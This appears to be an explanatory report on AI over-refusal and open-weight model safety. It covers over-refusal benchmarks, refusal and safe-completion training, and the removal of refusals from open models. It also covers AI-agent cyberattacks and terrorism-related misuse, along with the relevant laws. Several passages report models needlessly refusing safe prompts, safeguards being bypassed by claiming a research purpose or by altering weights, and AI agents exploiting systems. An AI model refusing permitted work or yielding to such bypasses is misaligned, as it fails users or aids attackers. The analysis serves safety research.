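A model over-refuses when it declines a request it could have answered safely. Ordinary requests rarely cause this, so testers write prompts that sound dangerous but aren't. They also need harmful prompts, because a model that answers everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

XSTest, the best-known test, has 250 hand-written safe prompts, along with unsafe ones for contrast. The early version that Bianchi and colleagues used had ten prompts of each of five types. The first type uses a word with two meanings, as in shooting a photo. The second uses a figure of speech, such as killing time, and the third describes a violent-sounding act with a harmless target, such as killing weeds. The last two types ask nonsensical questions about discrimination, such as why black olives are weaker than men.

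XSTest has become too easy for many newer models. Llama 3 70B, for example, answers nearly all of the test's safe prompts. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025) therefore used language models to write a much larger test, *OR-Bench*, with 80,000 safe prompts, about 1,000 especially difficult ones and 600 harmful ones.

They had Mixtral, a Mistral AI model with few safety restrictions, write harmful requests in ten categories. Mixtral then rewrote each one as five safe requests that an overly cautious model might still refuse. For example, a good model would decline a request asking how to kill a person but answer its safe counterpart, which asks how to make a realistic-looking prop knife for a play.

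Some of the rewritten prompts were still harmful, so three other language models voted on each one. The researchers estimated how many harmful prompts would get through. Suppose 100 of 1,000 prompts are harmful, and the vote passes 16 per cent of those and 96 per cent of the safe ones. The final set contains 16 harmful prompts and 864 safe ones, so about 1.8 per cent of it is harmful.

A later check suggests a much higher figure. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) had a different language model examine OR-Bench prompts, and it judged about 20 per cent of them harmful enough to refuse. Either judge could be wrong, but a model that refuses 10 per cent of OR-Bench may not be making any mistakes.

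Among the 32 models that Cui, Chiang and colleagues tested, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings. Al Hasan and Biswas, whose tests also included OR-Bench, found almost no correlation between harmful compliance and needless refusal in a different group of models. How the difficult prompts were chosen may explain part of the difference. A safe prompt qualified only if at least three leading models had refused it, which makes cautious models more likely to score badly. Newer models tended to refuse fewer safe prompts than older ones from the same company, so developers can reduce needless refusals.

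### Why refusals need harmless examples beside them

*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained only on refusals. The researchers, from Multiverse Computing, wanted Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. They trained it on about 40,000 manipulative requests, each paired with a refusal the model had written when told to decline.

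The model's refusal rate for political manipulation rose from 9.47 to 84.75 per cent. Although the training covered only politics, the average share of unsafe answers on three general tests of harmful requests fell from 26.26 to 0.14 per cent. But the model also refused 74 per cent of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 2 per cent. It had mostly learned to refuse, yet it would have ranked best on harmfulness alone because it gave the fewest harmful answers of any configuration.

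The researchers then added harmless requests, with answers, to a slightly smaller set of refusals. With about 5,000 answers written by another model, Qwen3-8B refused 15.2 per cent of XSTest's safe prompts. When Qwen3-8B wrote the answers itself and a classifier checked them, it refused 5.2 per cent, with a modest rise in harmful answers. The two sets differed in more than which model wrote the answers, so the classifier check may also have contributed to the drop in refusals.

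In another experiment, the researchers added to the training data about 5,000 harmless requests on the same political subjects as the harmful ones. They then tested the model on new pairs of harmful and harmless requests. Refusals of the harmless requests fell from 32.94 to 4.16 per cent, and refusals of the harmful ones fell from 91.88 to 87.72 per cent. For every hundred pairs, the model therefore answered about 29 more harmless requests and about four more harmful ones.

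A small number of well-chosen harmless examples may be enough. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that 248 harmless requests, written to contain the same warning signs as the harmful ones, gave a better balance of safety and over-refusal than about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca. Words such as "inject" and "drop" can signal a cyberattack but are routine in database work. A model learns little about this distinction from general instructions, because they seldom contain such words.

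The wording of the refusals also matters. In *Refuse without Refusal*, models trained only on explanations of why a request was harmful made fewer false refusals than models trained on statements such as "I can't help with that", with both 256 and 2,048 safety examples. Unlike a stock refusal, which fits almost any request, an explanation has to mention what is wrong with the specific request.

### Refusals in authorised security work

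Over-refusal could be most harmful in security work, because people who defend software have to find weaknesses and sometimes show that an attacker could use them. In *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, David and Gervais (2026) tested whether harmlessness training interferes with this work. They tested four standard open models and a less restricted version of each, made by a third party. Each model attempted 30 tasks five times on a closed computer system, such as finding a planted flaw or confirming that a repair worked.

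The restrictions initially seemed to hurt performance. Google's Gemma 4 31B succeeded in one of 150 attempts, while its less restricted version succeeded in 21. The smaller Gemma 4 26B never succeeded, but its less restricted version succeeded 16 times.

But refusals didn't cause the larger (31B) model's failures, since neither version of it refused anything in this comparison. The standard version read the right files but was less likely to name the faulty function. Both less restricted Gemma models also did better at ordinary programming tasks, where the standard models had no reason for caution. Telling the standard 31B model that the work was authorised didn't help. On a subset of ten tasks, it failed all 50 attempts with each version of that message.

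By contrast, the standard version succeeded more often in the other two pairs. The standard Qwen2.5-Coder 7B succeeded eight times and its less restricted version three times. The standard Llama 3.1 8B succeeded five times and its less restricted version never did, mainly because it kept failing to use its tools correctly. The less restricted Llama also attempted unsafe actions in 3.3 per cent of its runs, and the less restricted version of the smaller Gemma did so in 5.3 per cent.

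David and Gervais therefore found no clear evidence that refusals made authorised security work less successful. Their test might have missed a moderate effect, because the tasks were so hard that nearly every run failed. The less restricted versions may also differ from the originals in more than their willingness to help. A cleaner test would compare two models trained identically except for the harmlessness data, on tasks that both could often complete.

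### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI developed safe completion as an alternative to refusal training because a request often doesn't reveal why someone is making it. In OpenAI's example, its o3 model, which had learned to refuse requests that seemed malicious, fully answered a question about igniting fireworks but refused a slightly more suspicious wording that asked for the same information. Someone with bad intentions could therefore get the answer by wording the question as an engineer would.

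Safe-completion training judges what the model writes instead. In the first stage, the model learns from examples to choose among three responses. It answers harmless requests fully, gives general guidance when details could be dangerous, and declines with an explanation and alternatives when even general help would be unsafe. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, each answer receives the reward

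r = h × s

Here h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A serious violation of OpenAI's content policy sets s to 0, and minor violations lower it. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as suggesting a lawful way to reach the same goal, so a good refusal can score fairly high.

Suppose someone asks an ambiguous question about a dangerous chemical. These scores are invented.

| Answer | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward |
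|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with dangerous details | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed answer with a minor violation | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| General guidance within the policy | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| One-sentence refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Multiplying the scores means that no amount of helpfulness can make up for a serious violation, whereas a helpful enough answer could do so under the Peking University team's formula, which subtracts a weighted penalty for harm. The one-sentence refusal also scores poorly, so training favors responses that offer something useful. But the minor violation narrowly beats the safe guidance, and would lose if its safety score were 0.6 instead of 0.7. The developer still has to decide how much help justifies a small risk, and now does so by setting the safety scale.

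OpenAI compared the two kinds of training in two otherwise matched models, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The model trained for safe completion was safer on ambiguous prompts and about equally safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. Its safe answers were also more helpful, slightly so for benign and ambiguous prompts and by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious ones.

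That last gain comes partly from how helpfulness was scored. A flat refusal automatically received the lowest score, and a refusal with safety advice received at least one point more. The gain does not mean that the model helped people carry out malicious plans.

GPT-5, which OpenAI trained for safe completion, gave safe answers more often than o3, by nine percentage points on ambiguous prompts and ten on malicious ones. Its unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful. On prompts related to biological risks, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the matched pair is better evidence about the effect of the training.

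OpenAI also hired outside reviewers, who judged answers to 2,000 prompts without seeing its policy. They rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87 per cent for the matched refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30 per cent, with the rest tied. Their ratings make the result more convincing, because the automatic grader applied the same policy that OpenAI had used in training.

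### Can models tell the difference?

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) introduces an independent test of safe completion. The test has 115 sets of prompts, each based on a single task. Each set contains one prompt with a harmless purpose, one with a malicious purpose, one that could have either, and four rewordings of that ambiguous prompt. Because the task stays the same within a set, a change in the answer should reflect the user's apparent purpose rather than the subject.

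The researchers tested 20 models and scored each answer for helpfulness, giving unsafe answers zero. GPT-5.4 did best, averaging 0.56 out of 1, and the average across all models was 0.42. No model could reach 1, because a safe answer to a malicious request can usually give only limited help. On the ambiguous prompts alone, GPT-5.4 scored 0.63 and the average was 0.48.

Small changes in wording often changed whether the models answered safely. Each ambiguous prompt had five versions, and the models answered all five safely in 53 per cent of cases, all five unsafely in 21 per cent, and only some safely in 25 per cent. Someone who gets a safe answer to an ambiguous request may therefore get an unsafe one by rephrasing it.

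The researchers also sorted the answers to ambiguous prompts by the kind of help they gave.

| Kind of answer | Share of answers (%) | Unsafe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| General information on the original request | 22.01 | 58.14 |
| Concrete help with a safer version of the task | 54.18 | 18.65 |
| Direct answer to the original request | 21.60 | 52.06 |

Outright refusals made up the small remainder. Surprisingly, general answers were unsafe about as often as direct ones. An answer without step-by-step instructions can still reveal how a harmful method works or where a target is weak. Models may also have tended to give general answers to the most dangerous requests, in which case the table overstates the risk of answering in general terms. Even so, a developer who trains a model to leave out the details can't assume the result is safe.

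Some unsafe answers came from models that could recognize the risk. The researchers showed each model the ambiguous prompts it had answered unsafely and asked what kind of response would be appropriate. GPT-5.4 often recommended limiting or refusing the answer, although it had not limited its original answers. Other models more often recommended answering without limits, so they may need different training.

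The exact figures depend on an automatic judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the 20 models tested. GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, which could have given it an advantage. On ambiguous prompts, the judge's harm ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3, while a single person's ratings differed from the average of the others by 0.56. This disagreement among people limits how precisely a model can be trained to handle such cases.

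### What open developers have published

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes safety scores for successive stages of its Olmo models. Ettinger and colleagues report these scores for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Test | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Olmo 3 | Olmo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 66.5 | 69.7 | 73.5 | 89.7 |
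| WildJailbreak, disguised harmful requests | 17.6 | 17.5 | 25.6 | 71.7 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless requests | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 92.3 |

Olmo 3.1 handled disguised harmful requests far better than Olmo 3, but did somewhat worse on harmless ones. Its loss on harmless requests was much smaller than that of K2-V2, another open model in the same comparison, which scored 99.6 on the disguised harmful requests and only 5.7 on the harmless ones. These scores are for whole versions of a model, so they can't show how much of the change came from safety data.

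According to InfoQ (2025), Ai2 also released the data from Olmo 3's later training as a collection called Dolci, so other developers can inspect and reuse the examples.

The Swiss AI Initiative, which supports the open Apertus models, has gone further in measuring the effect of safety data. In October 2026 Neuwinger and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, released more than a million safety prompts in 44 languages under a permissive licence. They started with 2,500 harmful English prompts, replaced the words that made each one harmful with blanks, translated the rest and filled the blanks with harmful or harmless terms. The dataset therefore contains many pairs of similar requests that call for different answers. It also includes about 97,000 prompts that refer to local groups, events or institutions.

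Safety training in English often fails to carry over to other languages. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 chat model gave no unsafe answers to 200 harmful requests in English, but it gave unsafe answers to 13.7 per cent of their translations into other languages.

Neuwinger and colleagues then trained several finished chat models on a mixture of refusals, harmless answers and general instructions, followed by DPO. The table shows percentages before and after this training. The first two columns are averages over many languages.

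| Model | Unsafe answers | Refusals of harmless requests | General knowledge | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 6.3 | 61.6 → 61.7 | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 6.0 | 70.2 → 64.0 | 80.2 → 72.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 19.8 | 67.1 → 62.3 | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 5.3 | 72.0 → 63.6 | 84.0 → 68.5 |

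Every model became safer. Both Apertus models also refused fewer harmless requests, but Olmo 3 refused many more. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, because human reviewers agreed with only 65 per cent of the dataset's "harmless" labels, compared with 91 per cent of its "harmful" ones.

The losses in mathematics are much larger than anything Bianchi and colleagues found. The researchers suggest that the general instructions in the mixture may have been poor, and that supervised fine-tuning changed the models too aggressively. The table compares each retrained model with the original, so it can't separate the effect of the safety data from the effects of these two factors. A developer could do that by training a second copy on the general instructions alone.

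The researchers also started from the Apertus 8B base model, which is closer to what Hugging Face did with Zephyr. The resulting chat model gave unsafe answers to 1.5 per cent of the harmful requests and refused 7.7 per cent of the harmless ones. It scored 46.9 in mathematics, only three points below the base model but far below the official Apertus chat model's 63.3, so a developer would need better general training data to make a competitive assistant.

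### Is cost still a reason to leave it out?

Cost was already a weak reason to skip basic harmlessness training in 2023. Bianchi and colleagues published their results about a month before Hugging Face released Zephyr. Reviewing their 2,000 safe answers at a minute each would take about 33 hours, or roughly a week's work for one person. A developer in 2026 can download examples instead.

The extra computation is also small. Adding 3 per cent more data would lengthen one of Zephyr's four-hour runs by about seven minutes if training time grew in proportion. Safety examples are often shorter than ordinary conversations, so the actual increase could be smaller.

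Testing and adjustment cost more than the data or the computation. A developer has to check that the model still answers harmless requests and has kept its other abilities, and if not, change the training mixture and retrain. The Swiss results show that these checks are needed. But XSTest's 250 safe prompts are enough to catch a serious case of over-refusal, and a team that can train a chat model can run them.

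Cost is a better excuse for doing only basic harmlessness training. OpenAI's version of safe completion needs written policies for each kind of harm, a capable reasoning model to apply them, and reward models for both safety and helpfulness. Reliable behaviour in dozens of languages requires native speakers to check at least some of the data. A small team could reasonably release a model that handles clear requests in English well and ambiguous ones badly, as long as the team discloses these limits.

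Developers such as Nous Research, which favours neutral alignment, object to harmlessness training on principle, so cheaper data doesn't resolve their objection. But now that the data is cheaper, a developer who leaves the training out entirely in 2026 is choosing how the model should behave, whatever the budget.

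## What follows for safety once the weights are public?

Harmlessness training in an open-weight model probably prevents some casual misuse and protects people who never set out to do harm, but it won't stop a determined person. The evidence that people misuse open models is strongest for cyberattacks and much weaker for terrorism. A developer who omits this training can use other safeguards, though most of them work only if someone else applies them. The main AI laws in California, New York and the European Union barely apply to a small team that fine-tunes another company's model.

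### Is a removable safeguard worth having?

People can alter an open-weight model after its release so that it no longer refuses requests. In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap between Safety Trained and Helpful Only LLMs* (2025), the research organisation FAR.AI found that the dangerous capability of such altered models grows with their size.

Altered models are easy to find. NPR's Huo Jingnan reported in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026) that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024. Altering a model used to require an expert but now takes far less skill.

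These facts support an argument against harmlessness training in open models. A fraudster can download an altered copy, so the training mostly burdens honest users, who put up with its needless refusals. The usual reply is that most people use a model as they find it, and that even a small obstacle deters some people. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a review published in March 2026, accepts that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. Its highest goal is to make harmful changes troublesome enough to matter. So far, outside testers have usually overcome tamper-resistant training much sooner than its designers predicted.

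Both arguments can be right, because they concern different people. Suppose 1,000 people each send a chat model one plainly harmful request. The model gives a share *a* of them an unsafe answer. Of the rest, a share *d* go and find an altered model that always complies. The number who end up with an unsafe answer is

1,000 × ( a + (1 − a) × d )

Zephyr's beta version gave unsafe answers to 36 per cent of the requests in SimpleSafetyTests, so for that model *a* is 0.36. Suppose harmlessness training would have lowered it to 0.02. The values of *d* below are invented.

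| Share who look for an altered model (d) | Unsafe answers, Zephyr | Unsafe answers, with harmlessness training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 424 | 118 | 306 |
| 50% | 680 | 510 | 170 |
| 90% | 936 | 902 | 34 |

The difference is always 340 × (1 − d), so harmlessness training prevents most of the unsafe answers if few people would switch models, and hardly any if nearly everyone would.

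Nobody seems to have measured *d*, and it must vary widely with the person and the request. Someone in a crisis who asks an assistant about suicide is unlikely to look for a less careful one, while a criminal gang that expects to make money from fraud has a strong reason to. *d* also rises as altered models become easier to get. A developer who publishes a finished helpful-only model raises it a little more, because nobody has to alter that model.

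Counting the people harmlessness training stops also somewhat overstates its benefit, because those who would switch models are the most determined and probably do more than their share of the serious harm. For a large model with dangerous knowledge, a few such people may matter more than hundreds of idle requests. A model of Zephyr's size knows less, so idle requests and vulnerable users make up more of the problem, and defaults matter more.

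Some people oppose refusals on political grounds. The developer of one tool for removing them told NPR that unrestricted models would entrench existing power if only the powerful could use them. He has a point, since laboratories keep helpful-only versions of their models and rarely share them. But a model developer could meet his objection by publishing a permissive version alongside a stricter default.

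### What attackers have done with open models

The clearest evidence of real harm involving open models comes from cyberattacks. On 24 November 2026, three officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a post about these attacks, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). They had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026). The attackers were using software designed for testing an organisation's own defences, in which an AI agent looks for weaknesses and tries to exploit them. They ran it on "cheap, capable open models" or on commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. Some victims suffered outages, and others lost control of their systems.

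The officials did not think AI had given these attackers new kinds of ability. The attackers exploited only known weaknesses, and according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agents had no tools that a typical attacker lacked before. But the speed, persistence and cost of the attacks had changed. An agent tries everything, learns immediately from its failures and does not tire.

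Johnson gives an example from Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike. An attacker named a healthcare organisation in Argentina and told an AI agent to find a way in, with almost no further instructions. Within 90 minutes the agent had found a common type of flaw and exploited it. If every target took that long, one agent running continuously could attack 16 a day. A person could have carried out the same attack, but probably not on 16 organisations a day for so little money.

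It is harder to say what difference harmlessness training would have made. Loui mentioned open models such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose safeguards he called easy to overcome. At worst, an attacker who was refused could open a new session and ask again. Those models sometimes refused, so the attackers were getting past weak harmlessness training and didn't need a helpful-only model. The NCSC officials also mentioned resellers, which means some attackers were misusing closed models, and neither Johnson nor Martin gives a breakdown.

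Better harmlessness training might slow such attackers down, but it is hard to apply to cyber security because an agent probing a company's website for flaws does much the same thing whether or not the company hired someone to test it. GLM-5.2, for example, refused most openly malicious requests but none of the exploit-writing tasks that CAISI gave it.

Attackers don't need the best available model. A commentary in Lawfare describes an evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, a month or two after the closed models it was compared with. Kimi did about as well as the closed models on structured security tasks but was worse at finding and exploiting new flaws. The commentary concludes that free models are now extremely useful for organising several kinds of attack. Criminals who can't make their own model can buy one. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*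 (2026) reports that underground markets sell custom models and models that no longer refuse harmful requests. If one small developer added harmlessness training, attackers would therefore lose only one of many options.

The rise is recent. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November 2026, three weeks before the NCSC's post, that experts had not yet seen exploitation grow in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, since attackers can do more with AI while the total number of break-ins stays about the same.

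For now, the best remedy is for potential targets to protect their own systems. The NCSC officials said good security practice would prevent nearly everything they had seen. They added that these attacks are noisy and so easy to detect, although future tools may be stealthier.

### Terrorism and other violence

There is more evidence about how models answer terrorism-related requests than about what people have done with the answers. Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit, sent almost 2,500 requests based on real cases to 27 models. According to its report, *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), about a third of the answers gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. Some news coverage misreported this as a third of chatbots.

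The two models ranked safest were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. The four ranked lowest were two models from Mistral AI, which has long argued for guardrails outside the model, and two open models whose original safeguards had been removed. Those two modified models complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests.

The test also suggests that getting past intact harmlessness training can take little effort. Changing only the stated reason for a request, from causing harm to doing research, raised compliance from 17 to 42 per cent, and anyone can lie about their reason. Even so, the models still withheld help from more than half of the requests that cited research, which the stripped models almost never did.

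Researchers made these requests, so the results don't measure harm. Tech Against Terrorism keeps a record of more than 30 public cases in which AI helped someone plan or carry out terrorism or mass violence, and links them to more than 70 deaths. The attacks might still have happened and succeeded without AI.

The individual cases that journalists describe mostly involve ChatGPT, a closed model with harmlessness training. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) mentions two people, neither of whom needed a model that would explain how to carry out an attack. A 16-year-old in Finland wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help before stabbing classmates. The man suspected of starting the Pacific Palisades fire in California had generated pictures of burning cities and asked who would be legally responsible for a fire caused by a cigarette.

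In other cases the model's contribution is unknown. Prosecutors in Israel alleged that a minor consulted ChatGPT before attempting a stabbing at a police station in March 2025. According to the AI Incident Database (2026), public reporting doesn't establish what ChatGPT replied or whether its answers helped.

These cases do not show that terrorists ignore open models. OpenAI stores conversations, which investigators can obtain and prosecutors can quote in court. When someone runs a model on their own computer, others find out only if the police search the computer or the person talks about it. ChatGPT also has far more users than any open model, so it would turn up more often even if open models were riskier per user.

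NPR found only anecdotal evidence of how people use altered open models. People on X said they had used them to make pornography. A person in a chat room for supporters of Islamic State claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for attacking a building in the United States. On a crime forum, someone who wanted an AI to make scam calls got a recommendation for a tool that removes refusals. These accounts show interest and some experimentation, but NPR's report doesn't connect any of them to a completed attack or fraud.

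The evidence is stronger for image models. *Open Technical Problems* reports that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A generated image can itself be the illegal product, whereas someone still has to carry out an attack that a chat model describes. But the example shows that people will modify open models for criminal purposes on a large scale when the model produces exactly what they want. Fraudulent messages and blackmail are closer to the image case than bomb-making is.

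### What does a model add to what is already online?

Hartford and others who defend permissive models can point out that most dangerous information is already on the internet. To know whether a model's answer does harm, we have to compare it with what the same person would have found without the model.

Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) argue in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* that AI adds little. Writing for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the American military academy, they find that AI saves terrorists time and money on propaganda and research on targets, but that claims about recruitment and new methods of attack are mostly speculation. Terrorists have been able to study a target from a laptop for years, so a chat model helps them use information they could already get.

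They also argue that terrorists rarely lack information. Making and using a chemical or biological weapon takes practical skill, and al-Qaeda spent heavily on such weapons in the 1990s without showing that it could use them effectively. Terrorists usually prefer tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. For example, the Provisional IRA set off many of its bombs with a small Swiss timer made to remind drivers when their parking ran out.

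That preference may also make free chat models more attractive. A helpful-only model that someone can download and run in private is also cheap and easy to adapt, and users need no trick to get an answer from it. Glazzard and colleagues acknowledge that such tools are widely available but expect them to have little effect, at least in the near term. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* similarly calls the likely result "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

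Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, partly agrees. He told DW that a determined person will find most information eventually, but a model lets people with little time or ability get much further, much faster. His organisation tried to allow for this by counting only help that goes beyond an easy web search, and a third of the answers still met that standard. This may slightly overstate what the models add, since a patient attacker would do more than an easy search.

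A chat model can supply coaching and encouragement as well as information. Hadley distinguishes between finding a bomb-making manual and having a "bomb-making coach". Emily Klein, who studies online threats at the organisation Moonshot, told DW that a chatbot can speed up someone's path to violence by agreeing with their grievances, long before they ask for instructions. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at an American counterterrorism centre, told NPR that some altered models cheerfully praised the idea of building a bomb, and he worried about the effect on someone with no other company.

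A web search can't encourage a user, so the argument that the information is already online doesn't address this harm. It also seems to be the harm that a model trained only for helpfulness is most likely to do by default, since a judge of helpfulness may reward enthusiasm for the user's plans. There is still no good evidence of how often such encouragement changes what people do. Klein said there wasn't necessarily evidence that AI is creating more terrorists. Rueben Dass, a researcher in Singapore, expects more attacks to involve AI, but doesn't necessarily expect more attacks overall or more successful ones.

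For cyberattacks, it matters less whether a model reveals more than existing sources do. Attackers could already have used the public knowledge themselves, but now an agent does the work for them. The danger from an open model therefore depends increasingly on what it can do when connected to other software, and less on which facts it will reveal.

### Safeguards outside the chat model's training

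A developer who leaves out harmlessness training can still try to reduce misuse in other ways. The main options differ in who has to act for them to work.

| Safeguard | Who has to act | Does it still work on a private computer? |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings and licences | The user | Only if the user chooses to comply |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Whoever runs the model | Only if that person leaves them on |
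| Filtered pretraining data | The developer of the base model | Partly, and only for some subjects |
| Staged release | The chat model's developer, before publication | No, but it can reveal problems in time |

A warning is easy to write and lets careful users know what they are getting. Zephyr's model card included a fairly good one. A company looking for a customer service assistant might read the card and choose another model, or add a filter. A licence does a little more, because it gives the developer grounds to sue or to ask a host to remove a copy. But the developer first has to learn of the violation, which is hard when people use the model privately. None of the studies described here measured whether a warning or licence reduced misuse.

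Filters such as Mistral AI's moderation service work only if the operator chooses to use them, but *Open Technical Problems* still calls such tools very valuable to release alongside an open model. A developer could help most users by including a filter in the download and turning it on by default, so that people would have to deliberately choose to run the model without it. Harmlessness training gives roughly the same protection, but switching off a separate program takes even less effort than altering the weights.

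Developers can also filter the pretraining data to try to keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge, rather than teaching it to withhold that knowledge. The results so far depend on the subject. *Open Technical Problems* cites experiments in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats, and the effect withstood later changes to the model better than refusals do. OpenAI's attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss, however, was ineffective. Removing whole fields of science seems to work better than removing a niche topic. Removing toxic text doesn't produce a model that durably avoids toxicity.

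One team filtered its training data using less than 1 per cent of the computation that went into training the model. The main drawback was that the filter also removed many harmless documents. A filtered model can also still use information it is given later. When researchers gave one a text containing the answers, it could answer questions about biological threats effectively. An agent that can search the web might find such texts by itself.

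Filtering would do little about fraud, blackmail or harassment, because they rely on ordinary writing skills. A model that can draft a polite reminder from a bank can also draft a fake one. Cyber security is hard to filter too, since defenders and attackers need the same knowledge to find flaws.

Most developers of helpful-only models can't filter the base model's training data themselves. Hugging Face, for example, started with a base model whose training data it had never seen. Such a developer can at most choose a base model from a company that filtered its data and check whether the filtering worked.

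With a staged release, a developer lets a small group use the model first, or offers it only through a website, and publishes the weights later if nothing goes wrong. Until then, the developer can still withdraw the model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testing found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b this way, because that model's weights were public and were getting over 3 million downloads a month when the review came out.

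Developers can also release a model only partially, by keeping some of its layers on a server, tying it to particular hardware or encrypting it. *Open Technical Problems* treats all three methods as unsolved. Splitting the model makes it slow, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the hidden layers. Encryption is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, while Zephyr has 7 billion.

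A simpler version would be enough for a small team, which could run the model on a website for a few weeks, test it on a few hundred harmful requests and then decide whether to publish the weights. Such a test might have caught the rise in unsafe answers between Zephyr's alpha and beta versions. The team would learn more if it also considered what the model could do once altered. The review found only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported a test of this kind before release.

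Websites that host models, such as Hugging Face, can also limit access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes, according to NPR's description of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. These limits would affect many people at once, because most users download from a few large sites. But hosts have so many models that they struggle to find the ones that break their rules, and a removed model can reappear elsewhere. A rule about harmful purposes also wouldn't cover Zephyr, whose developers had no such purpose.

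### What the law requires of small developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier" developers, meaning those that have themselves used, or plan to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. A team that fine-tunes someone else's large model therefore doesn't take on the original company's duties. The law's heaviest requirement, publishing a safety framework, applies only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

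New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Its revenue threshold is also $500 million, so it will exempt almost every developer of a helpful-only model.

The EU AI Act has a wider reach, because it covers providers of general-purpose models well below the frontier. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat someone who modifies such a model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out that figure, the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model is a third of 10²³ operations.

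Zephyr shows how far a small project falls below these limits. One of its longer training runs took 64 processor-hours on Nvidia A100s, each of which can perform at most about 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the precision normally used for training. The run therefore used no more than

64 × 3,600 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 7.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

That is less than a four-hundredth of the European threshold and less than a millionth of the Californian one. A developer who repeated the project today would have no duties as a model provider under any of the three laws.

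A developer that crossed the European threshold would not have to add harmlessness training either. Providers of ordinary general-purpose models must document them, respect copyright and summarise their training data, though the Act excuses many open-source developers from the documentation. Only providers of the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must assess and reduce serious risks to society.

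Lawmakers had reason to exempt small teams, since a student who fine-tunes a model over a weekend can't write the safety framework that a company the size of OpenAI can, and a small model usually poses less danger. But a team can now fine-tune a very capable open-weight model with little computation, so the amount of computation it uses is an increasingly poor guide to what the finished model can do. A narrower rule could require developers to state whether a chat model had harmlessness training and how it performed on a standard set of harmful requests. This would add very little work for small developers.

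What a developer owes when it could have seen a crime coming is a harder question, and one outside these AI laws. DW reports that the Canadian province of British Columbia plans to sue OpenAI for failing to report the violent ChatGPT activity of an 18-year-old who later carried out a school shooting. A court can ask what OpenAI knew because the conversations passed through its computers. The developer of a downloaded model never sees its users' conversations, so it has nothing to report.
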